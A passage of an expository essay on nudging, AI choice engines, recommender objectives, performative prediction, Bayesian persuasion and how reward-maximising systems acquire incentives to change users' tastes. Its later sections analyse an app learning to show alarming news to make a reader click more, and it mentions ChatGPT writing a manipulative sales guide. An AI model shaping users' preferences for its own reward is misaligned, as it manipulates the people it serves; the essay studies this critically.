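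Koralus's second argument is about learning. He points to science and markets, where knowledge improves because many people try things separately and respond to what happens. A nudge depends on somebody's model of how the world works and what is good for people, and that model can go out of date. In his example, employees with final-salary pensions had little need to plan, which probably left them less able to cope when the schemes changed. Enrolling them in an index fund by default may help them now but leave them just as unprepared for the next change. An assistant that filters the options for most of a person's decisions would have this effect far more widely, because the person would seldom consider the options its model had ruled out. Criteria set centrally also attract people who want to exploit them. Koralus notes that agencies that once sold better positions in search results now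 also sell appearances in ChatGPT's answers.

Koralus would rather have assistants that ask questions, like a good philosophy tutor who makes sure that a student has faced the main difficulties with her view but doesn't push her towards his own. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, in which a judgement would survive the questions that a person could reasonably be expected to consider. He uses a food delivery app to show how a choice can fall short of this. A hurried customer is about to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which she would also choose after careful thought. A large sign then shows her what is most popular in her area today. She worries about missing out and orders that instead, for a reason she would reject if she stopped to consider it. An assistant could ask her what she wanted from dinner. The assistant would also have to be private and under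 her own control, and Koralus wants many such assistants to compete.

Koralus concedes that questions, such as "Have you seen what's most popular today?", can manipulate too. He therefore requires that the assistant seek the truth, which is a demanding standard for a commercial product and hard for a customer to check. The tutor's opinions also guide his choice of questions. An assistant that decides what a person should think about next is still a choice architect, although it perhaps leaves more of the thinking to that person.

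### Degree and kind

Defenders of the word "nudge" can reply that the critics are comparing hypernudges with an idealised picture of ordinary nudges, which people often don't notice either. Employees who stay in a default pension plan have often never looked at the form, and customers in Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria are not told that the food is arranged to influence their choices. If an influence had to be noticed to count as a nudge, many of the standard examples would not qualify. Nudges also don't always need secrecy to work. Mills cites several studies in which nudges remained effective when the researchers disclosed them, although in 2022 he knew of no study that had tested this with a hypernudge.

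Personalisation can also help the person being nudged. A uniform nudge may do good on average and still harm some people. Koralus cites research on sugary drinks in which warning labels had little effect on the people they were meant to help, those with poor self-control, and more effect on people who had no such problem and disliked the labels. Mills mentions a message meant to encourage saving that a minority of people took as permission to spend more now. A system that could tell these groups apart could spare some of them a useless or harmful nudge. Koralus responds by asking whose agent the system is. Few people would pay for an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, so such an assistant would probably be working for someone else. This is a good objection to central control, but not to personalisation itself. The students who got the right reminder about their aid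 applications, for example, do not seem to have been harmed by it.

The hardest reply for the critics to answer is that everything Yeung describes comes in degrees. Ordinary nudges can be personal, designers revise them, and some are hard to notice. If a hypernudge is made of nudges, as Mills holds, it is hard to say what would make it a new kind of influence.

But a difference in quantity can determine whether something meets the definition of a nudge. "Easy and cheap to avoid" sets a limit, even if a vague one, and enough small burdens will exceed it. Small influences can also add up to a strong one. If each new arrangement wins over 5 percent of the people who have resisted so far, a single default moves 5 people in 100, and twenty arrangements in a row move 64. (The real figure would probably be lower, since people who have already refused ten times tend to be harder to persuade.) A system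 that measures every response can also drop the arrangements that fail, which a printed form cannot do.

On this reasoning, "nudge" is the wrong word for a service that follows every refusal with another attempt and that people can't leave without losing touch with their friends. The word still fits the satnav, which readjusts just as fast, because the driver can switch it off. The features that Yeung identified make it easier for software to go beyond nudging, but whether a particular service has done so depends on what its users lose by refusing.

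## The view that it serves choices people would make anyway

Some people think most feeds, shops and assistants work like a satnav, which takes drivers where they have already decided to go. If a shop with a million books first shows a reader the ones she would have bought after a long search, she gets the same books in less time and can still look for others. The alternatives seem worse for her, because ranking by profit favours the shop and showing everyone the bestsellers favours readers with common tastes.

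### Choice engines

*Nudge* proposed a scheme to help people find what suits them, called RECAP (Record, Evaluate, and Compare Alternative Prices). In a later *Harvard Business Review* article, Thaler and Will Tucker, of the behavioural research organisation ideas42, described how governments had developed the idea. The Obama administration's version, Smart Disclosure, meant releasing complex information in standard formats that computers can read. Websites called choice engines can then use the data to compare products for a particular customer.

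Suppose a phone customer gives such a site a year of her records. One tariff costs $20 a month for 5 gigabytes, plus $10 for each extra gigabyte, and another costs $28 a month with no limit. She used 5 gigabytes in nine months and 9 gigabytes in each of the other three. The first tariff would have cost her $360, including $120 for extra data, and the second $336. To identify the better tariff for her, the site needs only her records, arithmetic and the safe guess that she would rather pay less for the same service.

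*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) extends the idea to AI "choice engines", which take some information about a person and her preferences and return one or more recommendations. A buyer might ask for a laptop under $1,200 that weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours. Sunstein told ChatGPT only that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and it suggested eight breeds. The list almost perfectly matched his tastes, though it put Labradors, his favorite, second. One satisfied user is weak evidence, but the example suggests that such a tool may need little information.

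Sunstein's main argument for personalisation is that people differ, as the warning labels on sugary drinks showed. Home energy reports are another example. On average, people would pay something to receive them, but some would pay not to. If 60 households out of 100 valued the report at $10 and the other 40 would pay $8 to avoid it, sending it to everyone would produce an average gain of $2.80 per household. Sending it only to those who want it would raise the gain to $6 without changing anyone's mind about the reports.

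Sunstein also wants choice engines to correct mistakes, which is a more ambitious aim. He cites a study in which car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A hybrid that costs $4,000 more than a similar petrol car and saves $8,000 in fuel, in today's money, would leave a buyer $4,000 better off. But these buyers would value the fuel saving at only $1,280 to $3,120, so they would turn the hybrid down. A choice engine could mark it "Best For You" and leave the other cars a click away. Sunstein admits that some research finds buyers quite attentive to fuel costs, so somebody has to show that they are making a mistake before correcting it.

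In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects this view with John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because people know their own circumstances better than any official does. An AI system may know what an official doesn't, and Sunstein thinks it can use that knowledge to overcome biases and gaps in information while leaving people free to choose. Personalisation is one way it can respect that freedom.

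He doesn't claim that existing systems generally behave like this. He writes that illiberal AI is already in place and wants legal safeguards against manipulation. In 2024, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car and got ten techniques, including quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. A seller who knows that a buyer neglects future costs can use that knowledge to sell her either a hybrid or an expensive loan.

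Even a well-meant choice engine may serve goals other than the user's. Sunstein suggests that one could rank cars partly by the damage from their carbon emissions, valued at perhaps $100 a ton. This ranking helps a buyer act on her values if she asks for it, but if the designer switches it on by default, it promotes a goal she may not share.

### Present wants, informed wants and later approval

"What a person would choose anyway" can mean several things. Suppose a woman is about to buy a large petrol car, but would buy a hybrid if she knew the running costs and gave them their proper weight. In three years, she might be glad to own either one, because people get used to their cars.

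A system that serves her present wants has to predict that she will choose the petrol car. It can learn to do this from the purchases of similar people, although earlier displays influenced what those people bought. Serving her informed wants is harder, because she has never made an informed choice that the system could learn from. The system has to estimate that choice from the purchases of better-informed buyers who resemble her, or calculate it from assumptions about which of her reasons are biases.

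It is easier to ask whether the buyer later approves of her choice, but a survey in three years can only record how she feels about the car she bought, not how she would have felt about the other one. The operator could show different recommendations to similar buyers and compare their satisfaction, but that would take years and would still show only the average difference between the groups.

*Liberal AI* appears to use the standard of what people would want if they were informed. According to *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay on the paper from Cosmos Institute, the paper's test is what people would choose if "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". Hausman's objection shows that information and bias raise different problems.

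### Preferences made on the spot

*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) starts from the finding that people often form their preferences when they face a choice. A long-standing vegetarian is unlikely to order steak, but her ranking of the unfamiliar vegetarian dishes at a Chinese restaurant might have been different if the menu had used another font. To show that the font led her into a mistake, we would need to know how she ranked the dishes independently of any menu, and she may have no such ranking.

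Economists call the attempt to recover people's true preferences from their flawed choices preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Hausman agrees. He describes a friend, a borderline diabetic, who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse one evening and regrets it the next morning. She thinks the dieter is her real self, but Hausman points out that she may really be an epicure who hasn't shaken off a strict upbringing. A complete record of her meals would show an AI system that she both diets and indulges, but not which self it should serve.

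This objection is weaker when the problem is ignorance. In Hausman's example, Gertrude in *Hamlet* drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. Once she knows about the poison, her own preferences are enough to show that she made a mistake. The phone customer is in a similar position if she wrongly thinks the $20 tariff is cheaper. Much of the useful work of choice engines is correcting such beliefs, which doesn't require purified preferences.

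*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purified preferences can make sense without an inner agent if rationality is understood structurally, as a matter of how a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. That may answer Infante and colleagues, but it probably doesn't help with the Chinese menu, because the vegetarian's other attitudes could fit equally well with choosing either the tofu or the aubergine.

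Hausman's solution relies on rules of thumb about what is good for most people. Fruit is healthier than mousse, health is good, and mousse has no other important benefit that fruit lacks. He thinks this justifies putting the fruit in front, since anyone who wants the mousse can easily take it. An AI system could presumably use more specific rules, such as different ones for diabetics and marathon runners. But such rules promote what is usually good for people like the user, which may differ from what she would choose. Hausman also defends nudges partly because they are weak, so his argument gives less support to a system that is very good at changing what people choose.

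### Knowledge that is not in the data

Defenders of nudging may hope that enough data will solve these problems. *Hot nudges on hazy landscapes* (Devereaux, 2025) describes the hope that systems trained on massive data sets could remove biases and errors from decisions. Devereaux had already compared such hopes with those of twentieth-century socialist planners in *The Nudge Wars*. Hayek argued against the planners that the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people, who often couldn't put it into words. Devereaux holds that nudgers need the same kind of knowledge, and that even perfect information about people's current preferences would not show how those preferences may change.

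For example, the records of similar buyers might predict that a man buying his first tent will want the lightest one. After a wet weekend in it, he cares far more about being able to stand up inside. No data about him from before the trip contained this preference, because he formed it by camping.

The usual reply is that a choice engine doesn't have to know as much as a planner. A satnav can direct someone to Leeds without knowing why she is going there. Sunstein, in his earlier paper on nudges and people's own judgements, calls this paternalism of means rather than ends. A choice engine can likewise ask its user what she is trying to achieve. Its predictions only have to be better than whatever she would otherwise rely on, such as a bestseller list, and she can reject them.

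This reply is convincing for novels and phone tariffs, where a bad recommendation does little harm and is soon noticed. It is weaker for pensions and careers. Someone who chooses a pension at fifty gets almost no feedback for fifteen years, and the records of earlier savers come from a different economy.

Devereaux also worries about the effect on everyone else. She compares making one method of deciding easier to subsidising a product, and thinks it could destroy institutions that store knowledge and help people decide. For example, if most campers take the recommended tent, fewer of them may write careful reviews or talk to the assistant in the camping shop. Both the system and the people who don't use it would then have less to learn from. Her argument gives a reason to expect this loss, but doesn't show how large it would be.

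### Approving of an acquired taste

Judging a nudge by the person's own later approval raises another problem, because the nudge can change the person who judges it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has taken up this problem. Sunstein discusses the case of Gretchen, who knowingly eats high-calorie lunches at work and likes them a lot. After her employer moves the salads to the front, she eats salad and likes that a lot too. Sunstein stipulates that Gretchen suffers from no bias, so the employer had no mistake to correct.

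To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a listener rates an evening of history podcasts at 8 and an evening of true crime at 4. Her app starts putting true crime first and playing the next episode automatically. After six months, she rates true crime at 9 and history at 5, and she is grateful to the app. The app has lowered the value of her evenings from 8 to 4 by her old ratings, but raised it from 5 to 9 by her new ones. If the app had not made these changes, she would still be listening contentedly to history and would still rate it at 8.

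Her gratitude therefore can't show that the nudge was good for her, since the nudge produced the taste that makes her grateful. Her old ratings can't settle the question either, because people who come to love opera usually disliked it at first, and few of them think their early dislike should have kept them from it.

One could count both sets of ratings, giving the later ones a weight of *w* and the earlier ones a weight of 1 − *w*. The evenings of true crime would be worth 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, and the evenings of history, which she would have gone on rating at 8, would be worth 8. The nudge scores higher only if *w* is more than 0.8. This method assumes that an 8 means the same before and after the change, which is hard to check. It is also open to abuse. If the later ratings get more weight because she will live with them for longer, an app can justify almost any change to her tastes by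 making it permanent.

It may be better to look at why the podcast listener approves. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who used to make phone calls while driving. Vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Jonathan can point to a danger that was there all along and would have mattered to him before if he had taken it seriously. The listener can only report that she now enjoys true crime. Her enjoyment is a good reason to listen to it tonight, but a weak defence of the app, which could have led her to enjoy almost anything. If the app had first asked whether she wanted to try something unfamiliar for a month, and she had said yes, the change would have been partly her own doing.

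Sunstein admits that it may not be entirely comforting if nudges pass the test by changing people's preferences, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. His answer to Mary's case was to ask directly which outcome is better for her, but this relies again on Hausman's rules of thumb, and therefore on somebody else's judgement.

### Less practice in judging

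A system can also worsen how people decide even if it predicts their choices correctly and leaves their tastes alone. In *Hypernudging and Predictive Design*, Simion (2025) argues that when a system continually adjusts to a person's behaviour and emotions, it promotes alignment with that behaviour over critical reflection. In Simion's view, autonomy then comes to mean "optimized responsiveness", which leaves less room for moral tension and disagreement.

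Suppose a man has bought bacon every week for years and has begun to wonder whether he should eat meat. His doubts haven't yet changed his orders. A grocery app that predicts his purchases well puts bacon on the first screen, one tap from the basket, and he buys it before he has thought about it. This gives his moral judgement less opportunity to affect what he does, although the app hasn't overruled it.

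Habit led people to repeat their choices long before there were apps, and a shopping list on the fridge has much the same effect. Software can even make it easier to act on a change of mind. Someone who decides to give up meat can tell a choice engine once, and it will leave meat out every week, but he has to make that decision first. Simion wants designers to leave room for people to resist and contest what a system offers. A modest way to do this would be to occasionally ask users whether last month's choices still suit them.

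Cosmos Institute makes a related objection to Sunstein's use of Mill. Mill thought that people usually know their own interests best, but also that they develop their judgement by using it, as they do their muscles. Someone who lets a choice engine make every important decision for ten years could opt out at any time, but after those ten years she might not be much good at choosing for herself. The essay cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments and 17 percent lower on exams they took without it.

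That result is only indirect evidence about choice engines. Students do assignments to learn, but hardly anyone shops for a fridge to get better at choosing one, and the time saved could go into decisions that matter more. The objection is stronger for choices that help people work out what they care about, such as whether to change career. Koralus's assistant, which asks questions, would suit those choices better than one that recommends an option.

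### Correcting a choice requires changing it

A nudge, by definition, alters behaviour. If the bookshop recommends exactly the book the reader would have bought anyway, it changes how long she spends looking but not what she buys, so it hasn't nudged her choice of book. A system that tracked people's actual choices perfectly would be a convenience, and the main objections to it would be Simion's and Mill's.

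A system that serves informed wants has to influence behaviour. The woman who is about to buy the petrol car will buy it unless something changes her mind. The choice engine might begin by showing her the fuel costs, which Sunstein would call a nudge and Hansen would not. This may fail. Sunstein cites research in which buyers given clear information about fuel economy still chose the same vehicles. The engine could then put the hybrid first, ask whether she is sure, or require several more clicks for the petrol car. Sunstein calls a choice engine with such barriers moderately paternalistic. If it required enough clicks, the petrol car would no longer be easy to get, so the arrangement would not be a nudge.

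A system that moves a user from the choice she would actually make toward the one she would ideally make is steering her, even if its only objective is her welfare. The further apart those choices are, the harder the system has to push, and the more it matters whether it has judged her ideal choice correctly. An operator therefore can't defend the same recommendation both as what she would have chosen anyway and as an improvement on her choice.

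## Predicting a choice and changing a choice

To find out whether a recommendation changes what a reader buys, the bookshop needs to compare, for each book, the probability that she buys it when the page recommends nothing with the probability that she buys it when the shop puts it first. A system can predict her purchases very well without anyone knowing the difference between these probabilities, and some objectives reward the system for increasing it.

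### Three ways to rank three books

Call the first probability *p*₀(*i*) and the second *p*₁(*i*), where *i* stands for the book. Tracking ranks books by the predicted probability that she will choose them:

Tracking score = *p*₀(*i*)

A profit objective multiplies the probability of a sale by the margin, *m*(*i*), which is what the shop earns on each copy after costs:

Expected profit = *p*₁(*i*) × *m*(*i*)

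An uplift objective ranks books by the change in probability that the recommendation causes:

Uplift = *p*₁(*i*) − *p*₀(*i*)

Suppose the shop is choosing between three books, with these invented figures:

| Book | Buys it unprompted, *p*₀ | Buys it if it comes first, *p*₁ | Margin, *m* | Expected profit | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.48 | 0.50 | £1.00 | £0.50 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | £1.50 | £0.45 | 0.10 |
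| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | £4.00 | £0.80 | 0.15 |

Ranking by tracking puts A first, perhaps the latest novel by a writer whose other books she owns. Ranking by expected profit puts C first, say an expensive illustrated history. Ranking by uplift also puts C first, followed by B and then A, the reverse of the tracking order. A comes last because nearly everyone who would buy it on the shop's recommendation would have bought it anyway.

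Now suppose the shop describes C more persuasively, and the chance of a sale from first place rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The expected profit rises to £1.40 and the uplift doubles to 0.30. The tracking score stays at 0.05, so tracking gives the shop no reason to rewrite the description. But the shop does have a reason if it judges its system by how often people buy what it recommends, because that measure is *p*₁, which persuasion raises.

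A high uplift isn't necessarily bad for the reader. With the original description, putting C first makes 15 more readers in 100 buy it. If they would otherwise have bought nothing, the shop earns an extra £60, and some of them may have found a book they love. If all 15 would otherwise have bought A, the shop loses £15 on A and is still £45 better off, but those readers end up with C instead of the book they would have chosen. C's uplift is 0.15 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

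The three objectives agree if the same book scores highest on all of them. In *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation*, Sato, Takemori and colleagues (2020) say that most recommender systems rely on the assumption that a recommendation raises the probability of a purchase in proportion to what it was already. Tracking and uplift would then rank all the books in the same order. If first place raised each book's chances by a tenth of their original value, the uplifts would be 0.048, 0.020 and 0.005. With equal margins, expected profit would give the same order too. Sato and colleagues warn that the assumption need not hold. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) gives the example of a shopper who would buy bottled water with 95 percent probability if the system recommended it, and an energy drink with 50 percent probability. The recommendation adds only 5 percentage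 points for the water but 30 for the energy drink. The paper therefore treats the energy drink as the better one for a seller to recommend, although the shopper is almost twice as likely to buy the water.

### Profit with a floor

De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach reviewed 135 papers on recommenders that use prices, profits and similar information to make a business more profitable (*Economic Recommender Systems*, 2023). The profit formula above is one of the earliest approaches they found. They acknowledge that systems designed around the company's interests may not recommend what is best for users. A shop that puts too much weight on profit can lose its customers' trust and eventually their business, so some later versions of the formula recommend the most profitable item among those that people are reasonably likely to buy.

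In the bookshop, a floor of 0.25 on *p*₁ would exclude C, and A would win with an expected profit of £0.50. But the persuasive description raises C's *p*₁ to 0.35, above the floor. This kind of rule protects the reader from books she doesn't want only if the shop can't persuade her to buy them.

A shop may be able to raise its profits a good deal before its recommendations become noticeably worse. *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2017) tested this in a simulation with a public set of film ratings. The researchers gave each film a random profit between $0 and $4 and moved the profitable ones up each user's top-ten list, as long as the user's predicted rating stayed above a floor. With a floor of about 4.5, the average profit per sale rose from about $2 to $3, and the recommendations lost very little accuracy. When the simulation assumed that people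 buy less as the predicted rating falls, lowering the floor below that level reduced profits.

The profits and purchases in this simulation were artificial, so it can't show how much a real shop would gain. Jannach and Adomavicius also describe a field study by Panniello and colleagues, who emailed recommendations to customers. Recommendations that balanced relevance against profit earned more than those that only matched customers' interests, and trust did not immediately fall. So concern for its reputation may restrain a shop less than one would hope, at least in the short run.

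### What she would have bought anyway

Uplift is hard to measure because, on a given visit, the shop either recommends a book to the reader or doesn't, and it never learns what she would have done in the other case. It has to compare groups of readers instead, and the obvious comparison can be badly wrong.

Suppose a book has 100 fans, half of whom will buy it whether or not the shop recommends it, and 100 other readers, a tenth of whom will. The true uplift from a recommendation is zero. The shop's software tries to predict purchases, so it recommends the book to 90 of the fans and only 10 of the others. Among the 100 readers who get the recommendation, 46 buy the book (45 fans and 1 other). Among the 100 who don't, 14 buy it (5 fans and 9 others). The shop could easily conclude that its recommendation raises the probability of a purchase by 32 percentage points.

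Sato and colleagues correct this by dividing each purchase by the probability that a reader of that kind would get the treatment the buyer got. The weighted total is then 45/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 60 purchases for the recommended group and 5/0.1 + 9/0.9 = 60 for the other group, so the estimated uplift is zero. The method only works if the shop sometimes recommends the book to unlikely buyers and sometimes withholds it from likely ones. If the shop always recommends the book to fans, it has no record of what fans do without the recommendation.

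In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) measured something close to uplift on Amazon without running an experiment. Recommendations appeared to bring in about 30 percent of visits to product pages. But a customer who clicks on a recommended hat while looking at winter gloves might have searched for a hat anyway. The researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended next to them stayed flat. If a page gains 1,000 visitors and 30 of them click through to a recommended product whose direct traffic hasn't changed, the recommendation probably caused those 30 visits.

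They found more than 4,000 such cases in the browsing records of 2.1 million people from 2013 and 2014. They estimated that at least 75 percent of the clicks on recommendations for these products would probably have happened without the recommendations. They also cite a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site with 600,000 users, where recommendations raised page views per user by only 5 to 9 percent.

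These figures support the view that recommendations mostly save people searching. However, they are more than ten years old and concern page views, not purchases. The Amazon recommendations were also of the "customers who bought this also bought" kind, which rely on people tending to want both products. A system that ranked products by uplift would favor those with the most clicks that wouldn't have happened without the recommendation, so it would probably have a larger effect.

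### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Even a shop that wants only to track its readers would find *p*₀ hard to learn, because it has arranged almost every page they have bought from. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

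*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that this happens whenever a model's predictions concern people. That seems too strong, because a prediction that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani called such predictions private and distinguished them from public ones, which can alter events. The bookshop's guess about a reader becomes public in this sense when the shop uses it to arrange her page.

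A public prediction can be exactly right and still have changed the outcome. Write *ŷ* for the share of readers that the shop predicts will buy a book and *y* for the share that does. Suppose the shop displays the book more prominently the higher its prediction, and that readers respond like this:

*y* = 0.2 + 0.5*ŷ*

Suppose 20 percent of readers buy a book when a shop doesn't promote it. If the shop predicts 20 percent and displays the book accordingly, 30 percent buy it. The shop raises its prediction to 30 percent, and sales rise to 35 percent. After several more rounds, the prediction settles at 40 percent, which matches sales exactly, although the shop has doubled the sales it claims only to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that it is always possible to find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass rigorous tests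 of accuracy, but that such predictions are not always desirable.

The retraining in this example follows the cycle that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes, in which developers train a model, its use changes the data, and they train the next version on the changed data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable when it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They compare such models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts them. Suppose two books are equally appealing, and each sells to 30 percent of readers from first place and 10 percent from second. If a shop starts with one of them on top, that book will outsell the other three to one, and the shop will leave it there. If the shop had started with the other book on top, its records would have favored that one just as strongly. The shop would discover that the books are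 equally appealing if it swapped them for a few randomly chosen readers, but not if it only collected more sales from the same page.

This is one way in which tracking fails to be neutral. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner identify another by splitting a model's average error into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use and θ the one that might replace it. D(φ) and D(θ) are the data that people produce under each model, and Risk(θ, D) is the average error of θ on data D. Then:

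Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right is the new model's error in predicting people as they behave now. Reducing it is ordinary learning. The term in brackets is the change in error that comes from people behaving differently under the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" to mean reducing this second term.

Suppose a model makes 20 errors in every 100 predictions about readers. One replacement makes only 15 because it predicts their existing behaviour better, without changing what they do. Another would make 22 errors on readers as they behave now, but it promotes the same bestseller to everyone, and so many people buy it that the model makes only 12. The second replacement scores better because it has made people easier to predict, so even an objective of pure accuracy can favour changing what people choose. Retraining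 on past data, however, only reduces errors on existing behaviour, and any effect it has on people's choices is accidental.

There is some evidence that such feedback does readers no good. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites work by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, who found in 2018 that training on the choices of people who had already received recommendations made users' behaviour more alike without making the recommendations more useful to them. Their results came from simulations, so the size of the effect on a real platform is uncertain. (People's tastes may also change over many rounds, which makes the records even harder to interpret.)

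The word "unprompted" is never quite accurate, because even a page that recommends nothing has to list its books in some order. A reader's *p*₀ for a book could be 0.20 on an alphabetical page and 0.10 on a page that lists the newest books first. An operator who says a recommendation only gave a reader what she would have chosen anyway should therefore say which page he is comparing it with.

### Choosing which facts come out

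A shop can also change a reader's decision by choosing which facts reach her, without telling her anything false or relying on any weakness in her reasoning. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start out believing there is a 30 percent chance the defendant is guilty. The judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

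The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which questions to ask the witnesses, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge knows how he designed the investigation. She revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Without an investigation, she would always acquit. If the investigation revealed the whole truth, she would convict 30 percent of defendants.

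The prosecutor can do better than that. His best investigation always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the evidence points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and for 3/7 × 70 = 30 of the innocent. When the judge sees such evidence, she calculates:

P(guilty | evidence of guilt) = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

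This is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

The judge hasn't made a mistake. Her beliefs still average out to the 30 percent she started with, since she is 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40. The prosecutor can't change this average, but he can choose how her beliefs are spread around it, and he never makes her surer of guilt than she needs to be to convict. His investigation also doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70 defendants. With his evidence, she is right about the 30 guilty ones and the 40 she acquits, which is also 70.

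The bookshop could achieve the same result with a sample chapter. Suppose 30 readers in 100 would enjoy book C, and each reader buys it if she thinks she has at least an even chance of enjoying it. The shop picks a chapter that appeals to those 30 readers and to 30 of the other 70. A reader who likes the chapter then has an even chance of enjoying the book, so all 60 buy it and 30 are disappointed. If readers could try the whole book first, only the 30 who enjoyed it would buy it. Partial information can also help the people who receive it. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that Google can reduce congestion by giving drivers imprecise information about traffic.

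Unlike the prosecutor, who can't hide an unwelcome result, a real shop with 200 reviews of a book can look at all of them before choosing three to show. Few customers know how it chose them. Kamenica argues that the model can still apply when the sender already knows the facts, provided he follows a publicly known policy, as a school does when it grades many students. Software that ranks items for millions of readers also follows a rule, but the rule is often secret. A reader who doesn't know it may trust the evidence more than the judge would, so the shop might influence her even more than the prosecutor influences the judge.

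### Influence that works on Econs

By Thaler and Sunstein's test, a nudge changes what Humans do even though Econs would ignore it. The prosecutor's investigation meets the conditions on options and incentives, since he leaves both verdicts available and doesn't change what the judge gains from getting hers right. But it fails the test, because the judge reasons as an Econ would and doesn't ignore his evidence. Influence through the selection of evidence can therefore fall outside the definition of a nudge. The reason is that it would work on someone who had no biases and unlimited time to think, not that it is fast or personalised.

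Kamenica draws a similar boundary. He distinguishes three ways to influence behaviour: changing people's incentives, making an outcome easier to achieve, and giving people information. He calls only the third "persuasion" and places some nudges under the second. One of his examples is teaching drivers to open the car door with their right hand, which makes them turn and look for cyclists.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) takes the opposite view. It describes Bayesian persuasion as a popular way to formalise nudges, and treats the sender's choice of what to reveal as the nudge because that choice leaves the options and payoffs unchanged. This fits Sunstein's broad use of the word, which covers disclosing information. But the paper also says that nudges exploit limitations of human cognition such as limited attention, and the judge has no such limitations. It is hard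 to accept that explanation of how nudges work and also count the prosecutor's investigation as a nudge.

For a shop or a search engine, the answer often depends on how easily people can get the rest of the evidence. Suppose the shop shows three favourable reviews of book C and leaves the other 197 a click away. This passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, as the order of search results does, because an Econ who could read without effort would read all 200, while a busy Human might stop after three. If the shop removes the other 197, the Econ has to decide from what is left, as the judge does, and the selection can affect her decision however carefully she reasons. She is still free not to buy the book, but she has no easy way to find out what the missing reviews said.

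## How influence over users becomes a sub-goal

Suppose a news app shows a reader one article in the morning and one in the evening, and its objective is clicks. If it shows her calm articles, she clicks on each with a probability of 0.6. If it shows her alarming ones, the probability is only 0.5 in the morning, but the alarm changes her tastes, and by the evening it has risen to 0.8. The expected clicks for the day are:

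Calm: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

Alarming: 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3

An app that maximizes only the next click shows the reader the calm article in the morning, because her chance of clicking on it is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the alarming one. If the app maximizes the total of her morning and evening clicks, it shows her the alarming article instead. This loses a tenth of a click on average in the morning, but it makes her more excitable and so more likely to click in the evening. Making her excitable has become a sub-goal, although the designers specified only clicks as the goal.

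A system's horizon is the number of rounds it counts. Many systems also make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The calm articles then score 0.6 + 0.6γ and the alarming ones 0.5 + 0.8γ, so the alarming ones score higher if γ is above 0.5. A longer horizon increases the advantage of changing her tastes. Over ten articles without discounting, the alarming policy gets 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7 clicks if her tastes stay changed, and the calm one gets 6.

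The app doesn't need these probabilities in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various actions, observes the rewards that follow, and gradually chooses the actions that led to more reward more often. If it adds up rewards over the whole day, it can learn that alarming news in the morning tends to be followed by heavier use in the evening, even if it has no record of the reader's mood.

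### The path through the reader's tastes

The article affects the number of clicks in two ways:

article shown → click on that article

article shown → reader's tastes → clicks on later articles

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use diagrams of this kind to work out which things a system can gain from influencing. A system has an instrumental control incentive on something, such as a reader's tastes, if its decisions can affect its reward by influencing that thing.

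The formal definition compares two quantities. Let *U* be the total reward, *X* the reader's tastes, and *X_d* the tastes she would have had if the app had made some other decision, *d*. The app has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy (a rule for choosing that earns as much reward as possible), there is a decision *d* for which:

E[*U* with tastes *X_d*] ≠ E[*U*]

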